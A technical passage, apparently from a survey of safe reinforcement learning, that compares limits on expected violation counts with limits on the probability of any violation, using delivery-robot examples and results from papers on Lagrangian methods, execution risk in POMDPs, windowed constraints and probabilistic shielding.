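How much this matters depends on how violations are spread out. Suppose the robot passes three doorframes and has a 2% chance of scraping each. The any-violation probability is 0.0588, the same as for three stairwells, and the expected count is 0.06. A critic that reported 0.06 as a probability would hardly mislead anyone. But suppose the first scrape bends a wheel, which raises the chance of a scrape to 50% at every later doorframe. The expected count becomes

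$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.0196 \times 1.5 + 0.0192 \times 1 = 0.0886,$$

where 2, 1.5 and 1 are the expected totals when the first scrape happens at the first, second or third doorframe. The any-violation probability is still 0.0588, because the bent wheel only matters in runs that already contain a violation.

On a long route, treating the expected number of violations as the probability of at least one causes a large error, even if hitting one doorframe doesn't make hitting the next more likely. With 100 doorframes and a 2% chance of hitting each, the expected number of hits is 2, while the probability of at least one is 0.87. A network whose output lies between 0 and 1 can't represent an expected count of 2.

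SafeRL-Kit's critic avoids this error because it keeps Recovery RL's risk formula, which includes the factor. The critic does not count repeat violations, but this is a fault only if repeat violations matter.

Khonji writes the recursion with a probability of failure $r(s)$ in place of $v(s)$. This is convenient when the model doesn't specify exactly where a failure happens, but it is correct only if failing now doesn't change where the agent goes next. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of skidding in a hallway. If it skids, it scrapes the wall and slides into a cluttered room, where it has a 50% chance of another scrape. If it doesn't skid, it reaches an empty room and is safe. The probability of any violation is therefore 0.1. The average risk of the next room is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the recursion gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145$. This is too high because the recursion applies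 the average risk to the 90% of runs in which the robot doesn't skid, and none of those runs reach the cluttered room. The designer can avoid the error by making "skidding" a state of its own, so that $v$ is always 0 or 1.

### Pretending that the episode ended

The recursion for $P(s)$ does not use events after the first violation. A designer can therefore copy the environment, make every violation in the copy lead to an absorbing state, run the same policy there, and calculate the risk the same way as for a fall down the stairs.

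The result is exact because the copy and the real environment behave identically until the first violation, and once that happens, $N \ge 1$ regardless of what follows. This holds even for a policy that drives differently after a scrape, because only its behaviour before the scrape affects the result. The real robot doesn't have to stop and can keep learning from everything it does afterwards.

Another way to see this is to count only first violations. Let $u_t$ be 1 if step $t$ contains the first violation of the run and 0 otherwise:

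$$u_t = v_t \prod_{k<t} (1 - v_k), \qquad P(N \ge 1) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_t\Big].$$

The any-violation probability is therefore an expected sum. But $u_t$ depends on whether there has been an earlier violation, which can't be determined from the robot's position. In the absorbing copy, we know there hasn't been one if the run is still going.

Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, put the absorbing copy inside a planner and test it on problems that include highway driving. The planner keeps two sets of probabilities, each giving the chance that the vehicle is in a particular state at a particular step and takes a particular action. The first set follows the real transitions and determines the expected reward, so the vehicle goes on earning reward after a failure. The second set loses some of its probability at every failure,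 as though those runs had ended, and the total loss is the risk. For the three doorframes, the first set's total stays at 1, while the second's falls from 1 to 0.98, 0.9604 and 0.9412, a loss of 0.0588. The planner also forces both sets to use the same action in each state, since otherwise it could plan a safe route in the copy and a high-reward one in reality.

An agent that learns from experience can do the same thing with hardly any extra work, because its critic uses the same training targets as if the violation had ended the episode. It can also do without the recursion. In *Chance-Constrained POMDP Planning with Learned Neural Network Surrogates*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues label each step of a finished run with 1 if one or more failures occurred from that step to the end, and with 0 otherwise. A network trained to predict this label learns the probability of at least one violation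 directly.

For a fixed policy in an environment that the designer knows and can fully observe, the probability of at least one violation is no harder to calculate for scrapes, which let the episode continue, than for falls, which end it. An ordinary cost critic already estimates the expected number of violations. A designer who wants both quantities needs two critics for scrapes and only one for falls, which is more a nuisance than an obstacle. Estimating the expected total severity takes a third critic, with the damage at each step as the cost.

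Neither the copy nor the ordinary critic can estimate some other probabilities. For example, the probability of more than three scrapes depends on how many there have already been. Alyassi and Khonji handle limits of this type by adding the accumulated cost to the state.

Planning under a limit on $P(N \ge 1)$ is computationally hard, but this is also true when violations end the episode. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) proves that such planning is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The result is about halting risk, because the paper defines risky states as those in which the agent can take no further action. It holds even when the episode has only two steps, the agent has a single action and the environment is fully observed. The proof turns the knapsack problem, in which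 one picks the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, into a planning problem. Roughly speaking, the agent picks the situations in which to act, each with some reward and some risk, and has to keep the total risk under a limit.

Ayton and Williams (2018) point out in *Vulcan* that the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, because a risk the agent takes in one place reduces how much risk the limit allows elsewhere. This problem also arises whether or not the agent survives its failures.

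### No restraint after the first violation

The absorbing copy can evaluate a policy, but neither it nor a limit on the any-violation probability helps decide how the agent should behave after a violation. Once the robot has scraped a wall, $N \ge 1$ stays true, so further scrapes don't affect whether the policy meets the limit.

Suppose the robot first passes a doorframe that it can't avoid, with a 5% chance of a scrape. It then reaches a fork, where it can take a safe, wide corridor or a narrow one that saves time worth 10 points but carries a 20% chance of a scrape. The designer limits the probability of any violation during the whole run to 5%.

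The first doorframe uses up all the permitted risk, so a robot that gets past it without a scrape has to take the wide corridor. A robot that has already scraped it can take the narrow one without breaking the limit. The best policy under this limit is therefore to take the riskier corridor only after a scrape. Compared with always taking the wide corridor, this gains $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ points on average and leaves the probability of any violation at exactly 5%, but raises the expected number of violations from 0.05 to 0.06.

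A longer route makes the problem worse. With 100 such forks in a row, a robot that has scraped the first doorframe will take every narrow corridor and scrape 20 more walls on average. The expected number of violations per run is then $0.05 \times 21 = 1.05$, even though the policy satisfies a 5% limit.

The robot's best action at the fork depends on whether it has scraped the doorframe, even though its position and options are the same either way. A policy that uses only the current position can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't be optimal here. An optimal policy would also need a violation flag, a single bit that records whether a violation has occurred.

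When a violation ends the episode, there is no need to record whether one has already happened, so the risk is an ordinary cumulative cost in the same MDP as the reward. A standard result for constrained MDPs is that, under a limit on a cumulative cost, some policy that uses only the current state and time step does as well as any policy with memory, provided it can choose randomly between actions.

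Alyassi and Khonji's planner searches only for policies that depend on the state and the time step. If the state in its model of the fork were just the robot's position, it would choose the wide corridor every time. That is the best policy based on position and time step alone, but it earns half a point less than the policy with a flag.

Most designers would probably prefer the planner's answer. They presumably set a 5% limit because they dislike scrapes, and they wouldn't want a robot to stop being careful after the first one. In that case the limit is wrong, and a better optimiser will only exploit it more thoroughly. But a limit on $P(N \ge 1)$ is sometimes the right choice. If a robot carries samples through a sterile room, its first contact with a wall may contaminate the room and force staff to clean all of it. Ten more contacts before the cleaning would make little difference, so it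 would be sensible for the robot to hurry to finish its work.

Limits on the expected count have a different weakness. They apply to an average over all possible runs, so a policy can save its violations for unlikely situations. The wedging policy would satisfy a limit of 0.5 even if the robot leaned on the wall deliberately. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces pathological behaviour under expected-cost limits to a failure of Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from any point the agent reaches. A plan can satisfy the limit when judged from the start but break it badly when judged from a later point. To address this, the paper imposes a further limit at every point the agent can reach.

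A limit on halting risk has this weakness too. A robot that has a 1% chance of ending up on a certain landing can accept a 90% chance of falling once it is there, since this adds only 0.009 to its risk at the start. A limit on the expected count, though, includes every violation, so the robot with 100 forks would far exceed a limit of 0.5. Violations after the first go uncounted only under the limit on $P(N \ge 1)$.

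### When the agent doesn't know whether it has been safe

The violation flag helps only if the robot can detect its scrapes, and a robot without contact sensors may not be able to. Researchers model such cases with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observations give only partial information about the state. The agent maintains a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After each action, it works out which states it could have reached, then gives more weight to those that fit what it observes.

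Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derive execution risk, the planning term for the probability of at least one violation, for this setting. Their algorithm, RAO\*, plans a fixed number of steps ahead and discards any branch that is already too risky.

Write $r(b)$ for the probability that an agent with belief $b$ is in a forbidden state right now:

$$r(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,v(s).$$

It would be natural to put this into the earlier recursion and calculate $r(b) + (1 - r(b))$ times the average risk of the agent's next belief. But this repeats the mistake with the skidding robot. The factor $1 - r(b)$ covers only the cases in which the agent is safe now, whereas its next belief also covers cases in which it isn't. The correct calculation first removes the forbidden states from the belief and rescales what is left:

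$$b_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{b(s)\,(1 - v(s))}{1 - r(b)}.$$

It then predicts the next state and the next observation from $b_{\text{safe}}$ instead of $b$. If $b'_o$ is the belief that results from starting with $b_{\text{safe}}$, taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the execution risk is

$$\text{er}(b) = r(b) + (1 - r(b)) \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b_{\text{safe}}, a)\,\text{er}(b'_o).$$

Suppose the robot has to drive through two corridors, and there is a 50% chance that somebody has loaded it with the wrong map. With the right map, it never touches a wall. With the wrong map, it scrapes the wall in both corridors but can't detect the scrapes.

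The any-violation probability is 0.5, because the robot scrapes a wall if and only if it has the wrong map. The recursion with safe beliefs correctly gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. The risk in the first corridor is 0.5, and removing the cases with a scrape leaves only those with the right map, in which the second corridor has no risk. With ordinary beliefs, the robot is still unsure about its map in the second corridor, so the result is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. An ordinary cost critic would give $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

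If a scrape ended the episode, the robot could infer from the fact that it was still driving that it had been safe and that its map was right. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* uses this reasoning to justify safe beliefs. An agent that is still acting can't have been in a risky state earlier, because the episode would have ended there. Each step it takes therefore proves, without any extra sensing, that it hasn't yet committed a violation.

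A robot that keeps going after a scrape gets no such information, so it needs two beliefs. It uses the safe belief to calculate the any-violation probability of its plan, and the ordinary belief to predict its reward or where it will end up. If it calculates the any-violation probability from the ordinary belief, it gets 0.75 instead of the correct 0.5. If it reaches the second corridor and treats its safe belief as the truth, it will calculate a zero chance of scraping the wall, when the chance is still 0.5.

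Santana and colleagues present their derivation as an improvement on earlier ways of handling chance constraints, which limit the probability of an event, in constrained POMDPs. Those models limit an expected total cost. The simplest way to add a chance constraint is to assign a cost of 1 to each visit to a forbidden state, but this is correct only if the first violation ends the run. In the two-map example, this method would give a scrape a probability of 1, even though half of all robots never touch a wall.

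The assumption that violations end the run persisted after 2016. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* takes its notion of execution risk from RAO\*, but in its model the agent can't act after a violation. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* describes the constraint in RAO\* as a restriction on the "violating" states a run visits, which leaves open whether the run continues after a violation. Two papers can therefore use the same term and similar equations for problems that differ in what the agent learns from still being able to act.

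Moss and colleagues combine the immediate failure probability $p$ and the estimated later one $p'$ as $p + (1 - p)p'$, and say that this assumes independence. Their planner estimates $p'$ from the agent's ordinary next belief, so for the two maps the formula gives 0.75. This estimate is too high, and therefore cautious, as it is whenever an agent that fails now is also more likely to fail later. It would be too low, which is dangerous, if a failure made later ones less likely. Their network's training labels don't have this problem, since half of all runs through both corridors contain a scrape and the average label at the start is 0.5.

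The full method got good results in the paper's tests despite the approximation. With a target of 1%, it failed in about 1% of 100 runs on a task where the agent must work out its own position, and in none of 100 runs on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. However, a single failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The method also adjusts its risk threshold as it plans, so the results don't isolate the effect of the formula.

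Planning under partial observation takes a lot of computation whether or not violations end the episode. Alyassi and Khonji point out that existing methods have to go through the possible histories of actions and observations, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Their own planner avoids this growth, but it is for fully observed problems.

A robot that is unsure whether it has scraped a wall becomes reckless gradually, rather than all at once after the first scrape. Suppose it hears a thud at the first doorframe and estimates an 80% chance that it scraped the wall. The narrow corridor still carries a 20% chance of a scrape, but that scrape would be the first of the run only if the thud was something else. The corridor therefore adds just $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ to the probability of any violation, compared with 0.2 if the robot were sure it had been safe. The more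 likely the robot thinks it is that it has already scraped a wall, the more further risk the limit allows.

A bumper sensor would solve much of this problem. If it registered every scrape, then registering none in the first corridor would show that the robot had the right map, just as if scrapes ended the episode. But real sensors miss some scrapes. If a sensor misses 10% of them and never gives a false alarm, then even when it registers nothing in the first corridor, there is still a 9% chance that the map is wrong and the robot will scrape the wall in the second.

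## Limiting expected violations or the probability of any violation

A designer has to choose whether to limit the expected number of violations or the probability of any violation, and then find a policy that earns a lot of reward within that limit. Most standard tools are for limiting the expected number. Probability limits are harder to train with, so researchers often limit the expected number strictly enough to guarantee that the probability limit is met too.

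### Turning a limit into a price

A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP in which each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. The designer sets a limit $d$ and looks for the policy with the highest expected return that satisfies the cumulative-cost constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1$, the left-hand side is the expected violation count.

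Most algorithms for this problem are Lagrangian methods, which turn the limit into a price. The agent trains on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy for some episodes and measures the average total cost $\hat{C}$. It improves the policy using the current price, then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - d)\big).$$

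The penalty weight increases when the agent exceeds the limit and decreases when the agent stays below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive carefully, earning 20 points with no scrapes, or fast, earning 40 points with an average of 5 scrapes. The designer allows an average of 3 scrapes per run. Driving fast is worth $40 - 5\lambda$, which beats careful driving as long as $\lambda$ is below 4. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.5$, the robot first drives fast and exceeds the limit by 2 scrapes, so $\lambda$ rises by 1 per round until it passes 4. The robot then drives carefully, and $\lambda$ falls by 1.5 per round. In the long run, the robot drives fast in 60% of rounds, averaging 3 scrapes and 32 points.

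This average meets the limit, but a designer who stops training in the wrong round deploys a robot that scrapes 5 walls per run. A single policy that chose fast driving at random 60% of the time would avoid the problem. Neural network policies change more gradually than this robot, which switches between two policies, but their violations per run can still rise above and fall below the limit during training.

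Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of cumulative-cost constraints to their similarity to ordinary returns. If $\lambda$ times the cost is subtracted from the reward, a policy's value is its return minus $\lambda$ times its expected cost, so existing algorithms need few changes. The survey's table of representative work has 22 entries for cumulative-cost constraints and only four for limits on the probability of any violation. The former are also more common in widely used software libraries, so a newcomer can run a Lagrangian method without writing one.

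Limiting expected violations also suits benchmarks in which episodes continue after violations. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and the later Safety Gymnasium give the agent a cost signal separate from the reward. If an early policy commits 40 violations per episode and a later one commits 12, the total cost reflects the improvement. The any-violation indicator is 1 in both cases and doesn't change until the agent completes an episode without a violation.

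### What an average permits

A common setting in Safety Gym is a limit of 25 on the expected total cost of a 1,000-step episode. An agent can meet this limit with 25 violating steps in every episode, or by spending one episode in 40 entirely in violation and committing no violations in the others. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that such limits can tolerate a violation in every run, which is unacceptable if the violation is a car hitting a pedestrian.

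Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts for about 0.7% as much as one at the start, so an agent can commit about 150 violations that late before they count as much as a single violation at the start.

The limit can also be written as a running balance, with the 25 permitted violations spread evenly over the 1,000 steps. Each safe step adds 0.025 to the balance and each violation subtracts a net 0.975, so 39 safe steps offset one violation.

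Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, remove this credit. They give each state a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and call the state unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the cost is the robot's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and $\tau = 0.5$. A robot that spends eight steps at 0.4 and two at 0.9 has an average of 0.5, so it would satisfy a limit on the average. The step-wise violation is instead

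$$\sum_t \max\big(c(s_t) - \tau,\, 0\big).$$

The slow steps now contribute 0 and the fast ones 0.4 each, for a total of 0.8. The robot can bring this total to 0 only by never exceeding the threshold.

To never exceed the limit, the robot has to plan ahead, since a car about to hit a wall may still be in a permitted state. Xiong and colleagues work backwards from the last step. A state is potentially unsafe if it is already unsafe, or if every action has some chance of leading to a potentially unsafe state. An action is safe if it has no chance of leading to a potentially unsafe state.

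Their algorithm, SUCBVI, begins with no knowledge of the environment and assumes that everything is safe. After each episode it updates its cost estimates, adds any newly observed transitions, and recalculates which states are potentially unsafe. It then plans for the highest reward using only the actions that seem safe. The agent has to commit some violations to learn which states are unsafe. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Xiong and colleagues prove that the total violation over $M$ training steps in an environment with $S$ states grows no faster than $\sqrt{SM}$, plus a term that doesn't depend on $M$. The average violation per step therefore falls towards zero. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by some fixed margin, the bound does not grow with $M$.

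These guarantees only work if some policy has no chance of reaching an unsafe state. No such policy exists if the robot has to pass a doorframe with a 2% chance of scraping it. Also, in states that SUCBVI already classifies as potentially unsafe, no action rules out a violation, so it ignores safety costs and picks the action with the highest reward. A robot that is already speeding will therefore go much faster if that earns more reward. The bound still holds because the agent enters such a state only when an action has an outcome it hasn't seen before, and the number of such outcomes is limited.

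### Limiting the probability through the count

A designer who can tolerate a small risk can use the expected count to limit the any-violation probability, because $P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$. The gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] - P(N \ge 1) = \mathbb{E}[\max(N-1, 0)],$$

the expected number of violations after the first. An episode with steps 0 to $T$ has at most $T+1$ violations, so there is a bound in the other direction as well:

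$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; (T+1)\,P(N \ge 1).$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the first inequality into a cost that an ordinary algorithm can use. To keep the any-violation probability below $\delta$, they charge $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ for an unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ for a safe one. A run with $N$ unsafe steps then has a total cost of

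$$N\Big(1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}\Big) - (T+1-N)\frac{\delta}{T+1} = N - \delta.$$

If the expected total is at most 0, then $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$, so $P(N \ge 1) \le \delta$. Mestres and colleagues credit this undiscounted result to earlier work by Paternain and others, and also analyze the discounted case.

Safe steps receive credit here too, but very little. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 500 steps, each safe step adds 0.0002, so a run with no violations totals 0.1. A run with one violating step totals $-0.9$, and it takes nine clean runs to offset it. One run in ten can therefore contain a single violation, which is the risk the designer allowed.

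The method becomes too cautious when violations come in long stretches. If the robot gets stuck against a wall for 50 steps, that run exceeds the limit of 0.1 expected violations by 49.9, and it takes 499 clean runs to bring the average back down to the limit. The robot can therefore get stuck in only one run in 500, although the designer would have accepted one in ten.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward this caution can cost. Write $R_{\text{prob}}$ for the best return under the limit $P(N \ge 1) \le \delta$, and $R_{\text{count}}$ for the best return under $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. Let $p$ be the price of a violation at the count limit, meaning the reward that the agent would gain per extra expected violation if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. In these terms, their bound is

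$$R_{\text{count}} \;\le\; R_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; R_{\text{count}} + p\,\delta\, T.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the count limit also meets the probability limit. The right-hand inequality holds because a policy that meets the probability limit has an expected count of at most $\delta(T+1)$, and relaxing the count limit from $\delta$ to $\delta(T+1)$ permits $\delta T$ more expected violations, each worth at most $p$. The proof assumes that the agent can represent any policy.

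This bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose a narrow corridor saves the robot 10 points but carries a 20% chance of a scrape, so $p$ is 50 points. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound allows a loss of up to 2,500 points. The two limits coincide at $\delta = 0$, but the bound won't necessarily shrink steadily as $\delta$ falls, because $p$ may rise. In one of Chen and colleagues' navigation tasks, the bound shrank as they required more safety, but in another, where the agent used a cruder type of policy, it showed no clear trend.

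### Discounting and the robot experiments

The guarantee $P(N \ge 1) \le \delta$ holds only if the designer doesn't discount the cost. Otherwise, late violations count for too little. Mestres and colleagues prove that with discounting the any-violation probability is at most $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{-k}.$$

The worst case is a policy that commits all its violations on the last step. In the humanoid robot experiments, episodes have 500 steps, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\delta$ is 0.1. This makes $\kappa$ about 30, so the theorem's upper bound on the probability is about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 115. Neither bound restricts the probability, since both are above 1. Dividing the credit for safe steps by $\kappa$ restores the exact guarantee, but the humanoid would then receive 30 times less credit per safe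 step.

The theorem probably understates how safe training was. The algorithm estimates costs over stretches of 24 or 32 steps, and discounting over 32 steps reduces a violation's weight by at most about a quarter. Mestres and colleagues say their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, works as a filter on PPO. It calculates PPO's next change to the policy and checks the estimated effect on the safety cost. If the change passes, the algorithm makes it. Otherwise, it makes the nearest change that passes. In theory, if the initial policy is safe, this keeps the expected cost close to the limit throughout training with high probability. The experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions, such as the required number of episodes per update.

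Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground when squatting. Over five training runs, they measured the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. RSGF-RL kept to the height limits for squatting and crawling, while plain PPO did not. In walking, RSGF-RL committed substantially fewer violations than PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. In squatting, it was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, with very similar performance. Adding a fixed penalty to PPO worked about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which depends heavily on the task.

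The drone task contains both kinds of violation. Coming within 0.1 metres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena is a violation but doesn't end the episode, whereas contact does. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and earned a return similar to PPO's, which was higher but came with less safety. The humanoid and drone policies then worked on real robots without further training. These hardware tests are demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about how often the real robots would commit violations.

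Mestres and colleagues also tried directly limiting the probability of any violation, but found that this tended to stall learning. They suggest that the signal may be too sparse.

### Learning from whole runs

Chen and colleagues had already derived a way to train on the any-violation probability directly. It uses a policy gradient, which tells the algorithm how to adjust the policy by giving each action in a run a weight. Actions with large weights become more likely. When an algorithm maximises reward, an action's weight is the reward collected from that step onwards. For the probability of a clean run, the gradient is

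$$\nabla P(N = 0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad G = \prod_{t}(1 - v_t).$$

Every action in a run has the same weight $G$, which is 1 if the run contains no violations and 0 otherwise. A violation at any point removes the safety signal from every action in the run, including those that came before it.

This works for short runs but not for long ones. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation per step completes 82% of 20-step runs without a violation. With 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 has no violations, and the others contribute nothing to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance is so high that training may make no progress.

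Chen and colleagues reduce the variance with a safety critic. They replace $G$ with a weight that is different at each step:

$$\prod_{k \le t}(1 - v_k)\;\times\; \hat{q}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that the rest of the run will be clean. A run that is clean until step 800 now provides a safety signal for those 800 steps.

After the first violation, the product stays at 0. Only the reward then influences what the agent learns, so the training signal no longer discourages violations.

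The algorithm also adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$, here applied to the probability that a run has no violations. With a target of 95%, $\lambda$ falls by $0.05\eta$ after a run without violations and rises by $0.95\eta$ after a run with any, so it settles when one run in twenty contains a violation. Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced during training meet the target on average. The proof assumes that the algorithm almost fully optimises the policy between changes to $\lambda$, but in the experiments it makes only one policy update between changes.

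The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander that has to keep its speed below a limit. The lander can break the limit and keep flying, so the risk is non-halting. The target was for 95% of episodes to have no violation, and each figure here is an average over ten training runs. Without a constraint, 84.3% of episodes had no violation. A cumulative-cost method raised this to 89.0%. The basic policy-gradient version of the tested method reached 93.3%, and the version with a critic reached 95.3%, with a return close to that of the unconstrained agent.

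The cumulative-cost result is weak evidence about the constraint itself. By the inequality above, a policy with $\mathbb{E}[N] \le 0.05$ has no violations in at least 95% of runs. The method reached only 89.0%, so either its limit was looser than 0.05 or training failed to meet the limit.

The results in Safety Gym are more mixed. In a task where a simple robot navigates to goals, the version with a critic had a safety score of 94.3% and a return of 6.8, compared with 89.4% and 5.6 for a Lagrangian method. The unconstrained agent had a safety score of 80.6% and a return of 14.8, more than double that of either method. For a car-like robot, the version with a critic reached 99.1% safety with a return of 14.6, against 89.4% and 7.9 for the Lagrangian method, but the Lagrangian method's safety score had a standard deviation of 29.8 percentage points. A single failed run could explain the safety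 gap, since nine results of 99.3% and one of 0 would give almost exactly that mean and standard deviation.

### Short windows as a compromise

Chen and Paternain (2024), two of the same researchers, note in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the direct gradient's high variance hinders it in long tasks. Their method gives the agent a bonus $\lambda$ at each step if that step and the $w$ steps before it were all free of violations. With $w = 0$, the bonus depends only on the current step, which is equivalent to penalizing the number of violations. With $w = T$, the agent receives a single bonus if the whole run is free of violations. They chose an intermediate value, $w = 5$, so each bonus depends on six steps.

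The agent now loses $L + w$ bonuses for a stretch of $L$ violating steps in the middle of a run, because the bonuses resume only after $w = 5$ clean steps. It loses 6 bonuses instead of 1 for an isolated brush against a wall, and 55 instead of 50 for getting stuck for 50 steps. The wedging policy from the earlier comparison therefore loses $0.01 \times 55 = 0.55$ bonuses per run on average, and the brushing policy loses about $0.5 \times 6 = 3$. A penalty on the violation count would treat the two policies as equally bad. The window favours the wedging policy, which more often completes a clean run, as a limit on the probability of any violation would.

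The bonuses also resume after a violation, so the agent still has an incentive to avoid further violations. Neither version of the direct gradient provides this incentive.

Chen and Paternain prove that if the expected number of windows containing a violation is at most $\delta$, so is the probability of any violation. Taken literally, this limit can be even more cautious than a limit on the expected number of violations, because an isolated violation counts in up to six windows. Their algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ according to whether whole runs are free of violations, as the earlier method did, and doesn't enforce the limit on windows.

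They compared the methods on six simulated tasks with 200-step episodes and a target of 95% clean runs. A ball or a car had to travel along an avenue, move in circles, or reach a series of goals. Depending on the task, agents incurred costs for leaving the safe area, speeding or touching obstacles. Each cell gives the return, then the fraction of clean runs.

| Task | Price on the count | Whole-run gradient | Six-step window |
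|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374; 0.60 | 3; 0.61 | 380; 0.87 |
| Ball, circle | 103; 0.63 | 18; 0.81 | 143; 0.84 |
| Ball, reach | 0.93; 0.66 | -0.66; 0.76 | 1.48; 0.80 |
| Car, run | 241; 0.56 | 71; 0.87 | 230; 0.88 |
| Car, circle | 55; 0.75 | 27; 0.96 | 64; 0.82 |
| Car, reach | 1.18; 0.89 | 0.01; 0.97 | 1.69; 0.88 |

The window earned more reward than the penalty on the count in five tasks and was safer in five. It earned far more than the whole-run gradient in every task, but it never reached the 95% target. Only the whole-run gradient did, in two of the car tasks, where it earned less than half the window's reward. $\lambda$ rises on average while fewer than 95% of runs are clean, so either training stopped before $\lambda$ was high enough or the policies had stopped responding to it.

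### Using a known model

In all these training methods, the agent learns about risk by committing violations. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the risk before the agent acts.

Ayton and Williams' planner Vulcan does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. To stop a risk in one branch from using up the allowance for the others, Vulcan applies a separate condition to each history of states and actions. If every history meets its condition, the whole plan meets the limit. The search can then treat branches independently, although it may reject a plan in which a very safe branch would have made up for a risky one. In Ayton and Williams' tests, Vulcan's plans received a few percent less reward on average than the best plan, and Vulcan solved a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states in three minutes.

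Probabilistic shielding protects an agent while it learns, but the designer must know the transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, though not the rewards. For each state and action, a program first calculates the minimum probability of any violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. During training, the shield blocks any action for which this probability is above the limit, and the agent learns freely among the rest.

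If the shield applied the same limit afresh at every step, small risks could add up. Suppose the limit is 5% and the robot passes 100 junctions, each with a safe option and a shortcut that has a 4% chance of a scrape. The shield would permit each shortcut, because the robot could keep the risk from that point on at 4% by choosing the safe option at every later junction. But a robot that takes every shortcut has a 98% chance of at least one scrape. The shield therefore has to track how much of the allowed risk remains. After one shortcut without a scrape, the remaining allowance $x$ satisfies $0.04 + 0.96x = 0.05$, so $x$ is about 0.01 and the shield blocks the next shortcut.

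If the model is correct, this guarantee holds from the first training episode, which none of the learned methods can offer. But if the model is wrong and the real chance of a scrape is 10%, the shield will permit a shortcut it should have blocked. The designer also needs another rule for the rest of the run after the robot scrapes a wall.

### Which limits guarantee which

Wachi and colleagues compare seven common forms of safety constraint. The table shows what each guarantees. The table combines two forms that differ only in whether the threshold changes over time. "Every run" means with probability 1.

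| Limit | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Nothing about any single run |
| Expected violation count of at most $\delta$ | Any-violation probability of at most $\delta$, without discounting |
| Any-violation probability of at most $\delta$ | Expected count of at most $\delta(T+1)$ |
| Expected cost at each step | Expected total of at most the sum of the step limits |
| Total cost of every run | The same limit on the expected total |
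| Cost at each step of every run | The same limit on the expected cost at each step |

A limit on the expected count is a special case of one on the expected total cost, with a cost of 1 for each violation. The survey calls it a conservative approximation of a limit on the any-violation probability, because every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the probability limit, but not the other way round. (The survey's theorem names the limit on expected cost at each step instead, but its proof is about the expected count.)

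Wachi and colleagues also claim that a limit on the expected total cost can be converted into limits on the expected cost at each step. Their method sets each step's limit to the part of the total that the policy has not yet used, so the step limits differ between policies. The conversion fails if the limits are fixed in advance. Suppose an episode has two steps and the expected total may be at most 1. One policy costs 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and another does the reverse. Both are acceptable, so each step's limit would have to be at least 1. But those limits would also permit a policy that costs 1 on both steps, for a total of 2. A limit on the total cost of every run can be converted in a similar way, which requires the agent to keep track of the cost it has incurred so far.

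Classifying an algorithm by its constraint can obscure what the algorithm calculates. The survey lists Recovery RL under limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, but Recovery RL's risk formula gives the probability of any violation. The expected number and the probability differ in SafeRL-Kit's version, where the car keeps driving after a violation.

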